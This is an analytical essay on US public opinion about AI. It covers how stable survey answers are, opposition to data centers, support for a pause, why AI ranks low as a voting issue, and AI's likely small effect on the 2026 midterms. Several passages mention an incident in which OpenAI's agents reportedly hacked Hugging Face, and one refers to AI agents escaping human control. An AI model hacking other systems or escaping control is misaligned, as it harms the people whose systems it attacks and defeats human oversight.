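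Converse's nearly equal correlations therefore point to noise, as he and Achen agreed, but they disagreed about its source. A mixture of people with fixed views and people answering at random would also produce equal correlations, so the formula can't show whether the noise comes from the respondents or the question. Achen found that education and interest in politics explained little of the noise. This counts against the random-answering explanation, since one would expect the least interested people to answer at random most often.

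In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged many questions on the same subject to cancel out much of the noise. The more questions they averaged, the steadier people's views looked, eventually approaching the stability of party loyalty.

By Achen's argument, a single question about a pause on AI will make opinion look less settled than it is. But Americans had been arguing for decades about the role of government in the economy, while most had never considered a pause before 2023. The argument is weaker for an issue this new, because people may not yet have a fixed opinion for the question to measure.

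### The same people, four months apart

The best evidence on individuals comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeated interviews. Of the adults in its spring round, 93% answered again in the summer.

Opposition to new data centers in their own area rose by 12.5 points among these people (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), while support fell by 7.1 points. Random answers can't easily explain this shift, because switches in each direction would roughly cancel out, so many people must have changed their minds. In the full samples, the increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while the share who were somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%.

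Opinion on regulation barely changed among people interviewed twice. The share who said the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, which could also be due to chance.

The centre also published correlations between each person's answers in the two rounds. The correlation was 0.55 for data centers, 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People's forecasts of AI's impact were therefore about as repeatable as their reports of their own habits, although habits can also change between rounds. The 0.64 figure leaves out about 150 people, presumably those who were unsure in at least one round, and including them might well have lowered it. Even so, a correlation that high would be unlikely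 if people mostly made up their answers on the spot.

The list has no correlation for the regulation question, so the total could have stayed steady while people switched in both directions. The second round also ended on 19 July, before the public learned the full story of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

### When people hear the other side

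No published experiment seems to have given random groups of people the case for and against slowing AI and measured the difference. The closest, by Battiston and colleagues, tested arguments about automation and jobs.

Respondents read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or none, assigned at random. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, much as the industry does. The pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue, so they followed it more closely than most voters follow an advertisement.

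Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading an optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 points, a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points, and a balanced one, which gave both sides, raised it by 4.0 points. A clear majority favored intervention in every group.

The effects didn't last, either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups. A sample that size would probably miss the optimistic statement's small effect even if it had lasted, but it had a fair chance of detecting the pessimistic statement's effect.

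The industry's most attractive promise is that AI will cure diseases. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called this a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while the most persuasive reason against it got 64%. Yet 56% of the same sample said expert-level AI should never be developed, or only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The survey had no comparison group, but it shows that many people accept the industry's best argument and still want limits on development.

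Voters may also doubt that AI will deliver the promised cures. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which participants reacted to scripts for and against AI safety rules. They disbelieved many of the optimistic script's claims about health, food and the economy, and were unimpressed by the idea of AI as a patient tutor for children. The firm gives no percentages, and its main aim was to find a persuasive message for safety rules. It also says the optimistic script contained many weak arguments, so a stronger script might be more persuasive.

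An actual event seems to have persuaded people that AI could be catastrophic where warnings from executives had not. In July, the researchers cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, they told the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable effect, but without random assignment, some of it could come from other changes to the script.

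Competition with China is probably the industry's strongest argument. America's New Majority Project asked Americans about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Afterward, 33% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, "a 14% increase". That is a shift of about one person in seven if the increase is in percentage points, or about one in 25 if it is relative. Two-thirds still didn't choose speed, and the group gave no comparison figure for people who had also heard a counterargument.

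The same poll found that 74% didn't trust China's ruling party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Anyone who supports a pause only if China pauses too could easily stop supporting it. In the focus groups, some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Voters were also more evenly split than usual in a March 2026 Napolitan News Service poll, where 43% said the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation and 33% said it was strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. The cautious answer still came first, as it did in the surveys Swartz described.

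Deliberative Polls would be a tougher test. The organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefings and time for discussion with each other and with experts, and then survey them again. Stanford CDDRL, a centre that studies democracy, describes one on the use of AI in the public sector, which included a control group. Participants considered refugee placement, parole and a welfare-to-work programme, and became more supportive of using AI after learning about the cases.

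That doesn't mean information would also reduce support for slowing AI, because a tool that helps place refugees is very different from a superhuman system. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 poll of 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups for both. The poll dealt with Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and healthcare, not with the pace of AI development. A Deliberative Poll on a pause would be worth running.

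### Firm demands and soft ones

People most firmly support rules that keep AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreed. The agree/disagree format probably inflates that figure. But mandatory standards also got more support than either a ban or no regulation in forced-choice questions, and Annenberg's repeated interviews found little change in the demand for regulation. Support for a particular kind of oversight can be weaker. Only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required government review of powerful models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

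Public support for slower AI development has been broad for years, but it is mostly mild, as responses on the 2024 scale showed. People can also hold this view without favoring any particular action, so a politician can agree with it at little political risk.

Support for a pause is less firm than support for regulation. In the Bryson Gillette survey, a pause ranked among the three most popular approaches for people who had never used AI tools or had used them only once or twice. It didn't make the top three among monthly, weekly or daily users, or among those who scored highest on the knowledge test. This is only a ranking, so many regular users may support a pause too. But it suggests that a pause relies more than regulation does on support from people with little experience of AI, whose views are probably the easiest to change. However, 36% of respondents in Verasight's poll strongly supported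 a pause, more than twice the share who opposed it at all.

A ban on AI more powerful than today's has the least firm support of any demand, since about two-thirds of that support disappeared when the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory standards as an alternative.

Opposition to local data centers is harder to classify. People feel more strongly about data centers than about a pause, but much of that feeling developed only in recent months, and support for a local ban fell by a third when the alternative was a data center with safeguards. Developers who offer firm guarantees might win back some opponents.

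## Why does worry about AI not make it a top issue?

The evidence best supports two explanations, that most people haven't felt much harm from AI and that prices leave voters little room for other top concerns. Voters also see little difference between the parties on AI, but that probably affects how they vote more than what they worry about. Some AI worries appear under other headings, but too few to move AI far up the list. Doubt that government can control AI seems to explain little.

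### Harm that feels far away

In a January 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of registered voters said AI hadn't made much difference to their own lives, 26% said it had helped them, and 20% said it had harmed them. People were more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade and 17% expected a positive effect.

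Americans also expect job losses from AI to fall mostly on others. In March, seven in ten told Quinnipiac University that AI would cut jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 10% were very worried and 18% somewhat worried about losing their own jobs or hours to AI. That is about 40% of workers, since 30% of respondents weren't working. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, more Americans expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it, but the most common answer about their own lives, at 28%, was a somewhat positive effect (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*).

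If voters rank AI low because it seems remote from their own lives, it should rise in the rankings as they come to expect it to affect them. Some evidence fits this explanation. In the year to March 2026, AI rose quickly in Blue Rose Research's ranking of issues as more people came to expect harm in their own daily lives. In the poll that Jain described, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

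Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In January, one in five voters said AI had already harmed them, but a few months later only 6% put it in their top two issues. Even if everyone in that 6% had reported harm, about 70% of the voters who reported harm would still have ranked two other issues higher. The 70% is rough because the figures come from different polls, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

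Jain and his colleagues at The Argument expect AI to become a higher priority for voters only when a theoretical danger becomes real. Jain compared this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Overturning it was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. The incidents of summer 2026 look like a test of this idea, and AI's priority among voters barely changed. But the test was weak, because an attack on a company that hosts AI models changed nothing in most voters' lives. An AI failure that closed hospitals would be a better test.

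### Prices, the war and the president

Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Rowland that everyone feels price increases, while issues such as government debt are more abstract. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School Poll, said that people buy gasoline and groceries at least weekly, whereas rent or insurance may go up once a year. In the October poll that Rowland reported, inflation was the top issue for Democrats (47%), Republicans (45%) and independents (48%).

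If other problems crowd AI out, it should do worse when people can choose fewer issues, and it does. The same thing happened to the Iran war. In AP-NORC's October poll, where people could pick as many issues as they liked, 64% counted the war among the most important for their vote, but only 4% of voters in CNN's exit poll named foreign policy as their top concern, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). In the exit poll, 39% named the economy and 32% named democracy. The shares for the economy, democracy, immigration, healthcare, foreign policy and crime add up to 100%, so AI evidently wasn't on the list.

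Many voters also had President Trump in mind. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that in July, 42% of registered voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against him, and 22% saw it as a vote for him. When nearly two-thirds of voters see their vote as a judgment on the president, any single policy is unlikely to decide the election.

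Crowding out doesn't explain why AI got only 35% in the AP-NORC poll, where respondents could choose it without giving up prices. Growing worry about a top issue also doesn't necessarily reduce the share of people choosing minor ones. In the polls Rowland reported, inflation gained nine points from March to October, while the share choosing the national debt and government spending went from 14% to 13%. Perhaps the few people who pick a minor issue are committed enough to keep picking it. If so, cheaper gasoline would raise AI's share less than the crowding-out explanation suggests.

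### What the news puts in front of people

Agenda-setting is the idea that the news media decide which issues seem important. Its founding study is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, from 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked them to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and television newscasts covered each issue. The correlation between the voters' judgments and the coverage was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

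McCombs and Shaw thought the press had little influence over which side people take but a lot over which subjects they consider important. They warned that their correlations didn't prove this. Editors might instead be following their readers' concerns, although none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill and five were national. The correlation covers only a handful of issues, so its exact size means little. In a later review, McCombs reported a correlation of 0.78 between news magazines' coverage in the 1960s and answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question.

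Experiments are better evidence of cause. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder had people watch newscasts edited to include extra stories on a particular problem, such as weaknesses in American defences. Viewers who saw the defence stories came to rate defence as more important.

On this theory, AI should have become a higher priority for voters in September 2026. Rothschild (2026) wrote in the Axios article *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that fears over AI had "burst into the open". Yet AI didn't show up in the open-ended polls that followed. That doesn't refute the theory, because McCombs and Shaw compared issues with one another, so the prediction depends on AI's share of the news. AI was competing with a war, an election and rising prices, and most people in Engagious's August focus groups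 hadn't heard of the Hugging Face attack. Counting the stories on each subject by month and comparing the counts with Gallup's figures could test this explanation.

Even heavy coverage may not hold attention for long. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and down with ecology* that public interest in a domestic problem follows a cycle. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Dramatic events then alarm the public, who are also optimistic that society can fix the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would demand, including of themselves, and become discouraged or bored as a newer issue arrives. Afterwards the problem gets only occasional bursts of interest, though agencies set up while interest was high usually survive.

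Gallup's figures show that worry about AI jumped in early 2023 and then held steady. AI's low rank therefore doesn't fit the later stages of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public attention peaks and then fades. AI looks more like a problem in the first stage, when experts are alarmed but most people are occupied with other things.

Downs wrote that problems go through the cycle when most people don't suffer from them directly, when the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when they aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, since more voters told Fox News that it had helped them than harmed them. But AI agents escaping human control are a more exciting subject than smog, so AI might hold attention longer than most problems. Downs's own example, the environment, didn't hold attention. In January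 1996, people who chose the most important of fifteen national problems ranked it fourteenth, according to Resources, an environmental policy magazine.

### Neither party owns AI

A party "owns" an issue when voters think it would handle that issue better than its rivals. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, argued that candidates campaign on the issues their party owns, which makes voters judge the candidates by those issues. He argued that voters then back the party they trust on whatever concerns them. He tested this on presidential elections from 1960 to 1992 and found that voters' concerns helped to predict their votes even after he accounted for the standard predictors.

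In Pew Research Center's July poll, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI, compared with 21% to 33% on the eleven other issues. Republicans led 43% to 29% on crime, and Democrats led 42% to 28% on healthcare.

| Poll (2026) | Republicans | Democrats | Neither | Both, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March (registered voters) | 20% | 19% | 33% | 24% |
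| Fox News, 17–20 April (registered voters) | 46% | 51% | | |
| Pew Research Center, 6–12 July (adults) | 23% | 22% | 51% | |
| New York Times/Siena, September (voters) | 42% | 40% | | |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (adults) | | | About 40% | Nearly 20% |

The NBC News figures come from Particle.news' *NBC Poll*, the Siena figures from Rothschild, and the AP-NORC figures from the Los Angeles Times. "Neither" seems to fall from 51% in July to about 40% in September, probably because AP-NORC let people say they trust both parties equally and Pew didn't, rather than because the parties won anyone over. Together, the last two columns show that nearly 60% of AP-NORC's sample had no preferred party on AI, about the same as the 57% in NBC's poll six months earlier. In April, Fox News got 97% of voters to choose a party, which hides how many have no preference.

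Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Rothschild suggested this was because Trump wanted to build AI as fast as possible while other Republicans were more cautious, and Democrats had no common plan. Some candidates also changed sides. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that Texas governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to new data center permits after saying his state would be the "epicenter of AI development".

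Meier and Campbell's *Issue Voting* lists six conditions for voting on an issue, including that the candidates take different positions and that the voter knows what those positions are. A voter who somewhat supports a pause on AI can't vote for one if she can't tell which candidate wants it.

The lack of a clear party lead on AI is a good explanation of why concern about it might not affect votes, but a poor explanation of why so few people name AI as a problem. Pew's own figures are the best evidence against it. The parties were practically tied on economic policy, at 37% for Democrats and 36% for Republicans, yet the economy was still the subject voters most wanted to hear about. Republicans had a 14-point lead on crime, but crime was the top concern of only 3% in CNN's exit poll. Democrats led by 14 points on the environment, but climate change came last of the 11 topics in Gallup's October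 ratings. A party lead is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for an issue to be important to voters.

Either party could still claim AI as its issue. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Miami Herald (2026) that the bipartisan concern offered "real potential rewards" to whichever party convinced the public it had the right approach. Democrats may have begun to do this with data centers. A Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). However, Climate Power, a campaign group, publicised that result, and an advantage on data centers isn't necessarily an advantage on AI.

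### Worries counted under other headings

Pollsters may undercount concern about AI by filing some of it under jobs or the cost of living, but Gallup's September figures suggest that any undercount is too small to make AI a top issue. Suppose that everyone who named unemployment (1%) and one in ten of those who named the cost of living (13%) were thinking of AI. Adding them to the 1% who named technology would bring the total to a little over 3%, still far below immigration at 10%. These assumptions are generous, since most people who complain about the cost of living surely have groceries or rent in mind.

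Polls are most likely to miss worry about AI when voters express it as opposition to data centers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their worry about rising energy prices. But pollsters can also make the opposite mistake and count a complaint about water or noise as concern about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition to local data centers in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry.

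Some concern about AI goes uncounted, but on these figures most opposition to data centers is about the buildings themselves. Campaigners who treat all of that opposition as hidden support for slowing AI overestimate that support.

### Doubt that government can act

People may also see little point in demanding action from a government they expect to fail. In the January poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and Fox News reported that this share had changed little since 2023. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

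If this explanation is right, people who trust the government to regulate AI should treat it as more of a priority. The main groups in which more than half were confident were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%). But Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats. This does not support the explanation, although the evidence is only indirect because worry isn't the same as priority.

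Confidence in the government may mostly depend on who runs it. In February, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democrats who doubt this may simply not trust Trump to do it.

Distrust of government doesn't keep other problems off the list, either. Government and poor leadership were the most common answer to Gallup's question in September. Franklin said that both parties were "quite vague" about how they would fix prices, but voters still put inflation first. Doubt about government is more likely to discourage people from acting on a worry, for instance by calling a senator, than from having it.

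### Data centers, where AI came close

Most of AI is invisible to most people. Nazzaro and Frazin called data centers one of the only tangible representations of AI development. Data centers are the best available test of what happens when AI stops being distant.

Opposition to building one nearby rose fast in 2026, and it rose in every age group.

| Age | Opposed, February–March | Opposed, June–July | Change |
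|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 52% | 60% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 45% | 58% | +13 |
| 65 and over | 41% | 57% | +16 |

The figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026). Each group has only a few hundred people, so differences in how much they changed could be due to chance. Opposition to data centers also rose among heavy users of AI, from 48% to 60%, although they are much more hopeful about the technology than people who don't use it. This is another sign that opposing a data center isn't the same as opposing AI. But in CBS News exit polls, voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one.

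Distance explains this pattern well. Most voters don't live next to a data center, but anyone can picture one near their home, and majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas opposed having one nearby. Opposition also grew during months when prices and the war took up more of people's attention, so those concerns don't stop another issue from growing.

Data centers differ from other AI issues in more than their closeness to voters. They may raise electricity bills, so rising prices could add to the opposition instead of drawing attention away from it. People who doubt Washington can also ask a council or state to refuse a data center's permit, while nobody can refuse a permit for a more powerful AI model. Comparing people who have a data center planned nearby with similar people who don't would show how much of the opposition comes from closeness, and a pollster could ask both groups how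 high they rank AI as a whole.

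## Did AI change votes in the 2026 US midterm elections?

AI probably changed a small share of votes on 3 November 2026, perhaps enough to move the national margin by a point or two. Most of that effect would have come from anger at data centers. The election offers little evidence about support for slowing frontier AI, because few voters had a chance to vote for or against a pause. The contests in which AI featured most were about local data centers, electricity bills and safety rules.

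### What voters told the exit polls

In an exit poll, interviewers question voters as they leave polling places. Pollsters now add interviews by post, phone and internet to reach people who voted early, and they adjust the results as officials count the votes.

In early figures from CNN's exit poll, 23% of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gave the same total of 56%. By comparison, corruption and the cost of living were each a major factor for about nine in ten voters, according to CBS News (2026).

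Several news organisations published similar numbers, but they probably did not collect them independently. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for a number of outlets. The margin of error for the full sample is only 0.6 points either way, so sampling error is a smaller problem than how to interpret the answers.

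The question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about rogue AI and a farmer who objected to a data center's water use could both have answered "crucial". CBS News described the item more narrowly, as being about "AI data centers". The question also didn't measure which side voters took, so someone who wanted more data centers built quickly could have answered "crucial" too.

Some of these voters were probably thinking about their utility bills. Zahn (2026) reported for ABC News in *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* that 53% of House voters were very concerned about utility costs. Some candidates, mostly Democrats, had blamed data centers for high electricity bills and pressure on local water systems.

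Exit polls did record which side voters took on two related questions. In CNN's early figures, 76% opposed a data center in their own community. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Neither result shows support for slowing frontier AI, because a voter can want the data center built in another county, or expect harm from AI but think a slowdown would make things worse by helping China.

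About three times as many voters opposed a local data center as called AI and data centers crucial (23%). That 23% comes from voters rating the issue, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% or 2% who named AI in open-ended polls before the election.

### Why eight points is not the effect

In CNN's early figures, voters who called AI and data centers crucial backed Democrats by 66% to 31%, a lead of 35 points. They made up 23% of the electorate, so they contributed about 8 points (0.23 × 35) to the Democratic margin.

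The breakdown by sex in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) implies that Democrats won the national House vote by roughly 54% to 44% among the voters polled. If the crucial group supplied 8 points of that 10-point lead, everyone else favoured Democrats by only two or three points. A campaigner could easily conclude from this that AI won the House for the Democrats.

The same arithmetic gives absurd results for other groups.

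| Group | Share of voters | Democratic–Republican vote | Contribution to the Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI and data centers crucial (CNN, early figures) | 23% | 66–31 | +8 |
| Named the state of democracy as top issue (NBC) | 33% | 79–20 | +19 |
| Named the economy as top issue (NBC) | 39% | 52–46 | +2 |
| Named immigration as top issue (NBC) | 14% | 10–89 | −11 |
| Voted partly to oppose Trump (ABC) | 43% | 96% Democratic | about +40 |

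The NBC rows come from Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian report on the exit poll, and the ABC row from The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*. Opposition to Trump "contributed" about four times the Democrats' lead. The voter groups in these rows overlap, and many of their members would have voted the same way whatever issue they named. For example, 89% of the voters who named immigration voted Republican because Republicans were more likely to name it.

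The AI group may have leaned Democratic for the same reason. In ABC's table, Democrats voted Democratic by 98% to 2%, Republicans voted Republican by 93% to 6%, and independents favoured Democrats by 56% to 39%. If the AI group was 48% Democrats, 20% Republicans and 32% independents, and each part voted as its counterpart did nationally, the group would have favoured Democrats by 66% to 32%, close to CNN's figure, even if AI changed no votes.

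That mix requires about 32% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans to have called the subject crucial, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, the equivalent ratio for being very concerned about AI was lower, at 1.75 to 1. If that ratio applied here and independents fell halfway between the parties, voters who called the subject crucial would have backed Democrats by about 62% to 36%. That leaves about nine points of the Democrats' 35-point lead among these voters unexplained, worth about two points of the national margin.

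AI could account for anywhere from none to all of those two points. Voters who are furious with the president may rate every issue crucial, and Democrats already rated most issues higher in Gallup's October survey. Knowing the party mix of the voters who rated AI crucial would narrow the range considerably.

The number that matters is how many people voted differently because of AI. Let *g* be the group's share of the electorate and *s* the net share of the group that switched from Republican to Democrat because of the issue. Each switcher takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by

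Δ = 2 × *g* × *s*

If 2% of the crucial group switched, the margin shifted by 2 × 0.23 × 0.02, or about 0.9 points. If 5% switched, it shifted by 2.3 points. Turning out a new voter moves the margin half as much as converting one, because the other side doesn't lose a vote. If 2% of the group voted only because of AI, and all of them voted Democratic, the margin moved by less than half a point.

The 2% is an assumption chosen to show the scale. Nobody has measured *s*, and a single exit poll can't, because it interviews people only once, after they have voted. A pollster would also need to have asked the same people months earlier how they planned to vote and what they thought of AI.

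A shift of 0.9 points would also be too small to detect by comparing the result with the forecasts. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls had understated the Democratic margin by 4.7 points in the House vote and by an average of about four points across 27 races for governor and US Senate.

A shift of that size can still decide a very close race. On the morning after the election, ABC reported that the Mississippi Senate candidates were dozens of votes apart. AI could have decided a race that close, but so could other small influences, such as the weather or a late advertisement about petrol prices.

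### The larger explanation

Opposition to Trump and frustration with the economy explain the election more simply than AI does. CBS News (2026) called it clearly a referendum on Trump, driven partly by frustration with the economy. ABC found that three-quarters of House voters rated the economy negatively, and about eight in ten said inflation had caused their family moderate or severe hardship. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the Democrats' voters as united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most.

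The groups that moved furthest towards Democrats had plenty of reasons other than AI. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about seven in ten voters under 30 backed the Democrat for the House, whereas young voters split roughly evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. This shift is weak evidence that AI changed votes, even though young adults had also soured on AI faster than any other age group in Gallup's polling. About six in ten voters under 30 said they were voting partly to oppose Trump, and Hispanic voters and people on low incomes moved towards Democrats too. Voters under 30 also made up only about one in ten voters.

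AI may have influenced some votes through larger complaints about inequality and the cost of living. About seven in ten House voters told ABC that the economic system favours the wealthy, and they backed Democrats by about three to one. A Democrat who blamed a technology billionaire's data center for a family's electricity bill was talking about AI, inequality and the cost of living at once. If that message won a vote, it's unclear whether AI mattered or whether blaming any other large electricity user would have worked as well.

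### Candidates who ran against data centers

In Ohio, former senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centers a central part of his campaign and beat the Republican senator Jon Husted. Gina Hinojosa did the same in Texas and won the governorship. The Politico article *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and three Democrats in Pennsylvania as further examples.

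This list is weaker evidence than it looks because Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so a list of Democrats who campaigned on nearly anything would include many winners. Miller and colleagues themselves credit strong national headwinds against Republicans. A fair test would also count the candidates who attacked data centers and lost, and compare all the Democrats who attacked data centers with similar Democrats who didn't.

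Ohio is the better case for an effect, because its race was closer. Brown won by about 50% to 45%, or 223,000 votes out of roughly 4.6 million in ABC's count. Husted would have won if about 112,000 of Brown's voters, or 2.4% of all voters, had chosen him instead. If 23% of Ohio voters called AI and data centers crucial, as in the national figures, more than one in ten of them would have had to switch to Brown over the issue to account for his win. The share may have been higher in Ohio, a major site of data center construction, but even at 35%, about 7% of them would have had to switch.

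That is possible, but it would be a large effect for one issue. CBS News found that Brown led heavily among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community also voted for him, but this is weak evidence that the issue won him votes, because opposition was so widespread. Nationally, three-quarters of voters opposed one. A group that large has to resemble the whole electorate, which favoured Democrats, so most opponents of data centers would have voted Democratic even if they had never thought about the issue.

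The Democratic margin in Texas was too large for data centers to be a likely cause. Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race 55% to 43%, and Democrats took nearly every statewide office, even though Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in the state. Polls understated the Democratic margin by 8.9 points in both the Senate race and the governor's race, where Democrat Hinojosa campaigned against data centers. If that campaign had won her extra votes from late deciders, one might expect the polls to have understated her margin by more than Talarico's. This is a crude check, since any votes she won early would already have shown up in the polls.

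The best evidence against a large effect is CBS News's finding that most Republican voters opposed a new data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A conservative who dislikes data centers may still vote Republican because of abortion, taxes and immigration. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers in a campaign group's exit poll, but voters can prefer a party on one issue and still vote against it.

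Ballot measures let a conservative vote Republican for every office and still vote against a data center. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Bloomberg reported that 43 cities voted to restrict them, presumably counting on a slightly different basis.

These votes are the clearest sign in the election that public opinion about AI's physical presence can affect results. But campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where they expect to win, and these measures concerned where companies may build, not how powerful a model they may train.

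### The super PACs

A super PAC is an American campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Two rival networks of super PACs were dedicated to AI policy.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It runs a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big.

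Public First (the political group, not the polling firm) wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to counter the industry's spending.

The Bloomberg report describes both large networks as unabashed promoters of AI. They disagree about how much the government should regulate it and who should do the regulating. Even if Public First had won every race, the result would not have shown that voters wanted a pause.

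Estimates of AI super PAC spending vary. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, which is less than those two figures combined. Spending outside those seats, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, explains only a small part of the gap.

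Both networks' spending looks modest compared with other spending in the election. Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

Most of the contests in which AI groups spent heavily were either primaries between candidates of the same party or general elections that Republicans lost.

| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
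| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary, June | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores came second to Micah Lasher |
| North Carolina House seat, Democratic primary, March | More than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee (Public First) | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, US Senate | $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham (two committees with ties to Leading the Future) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
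| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Republican Aaron Flint (American Mission); more than $1 million against him (Guardrails Alliance) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | More than $500,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout (American Mission) | Buckhout lost |
| California House seat | More than $1 million against Democrat Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres (Guardrails Alliance) | Gonzalez-Torres won |

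The figures for Guardrails Alliance come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. Bloomberg reported a lower figure for Graham, more than $4.1 million.

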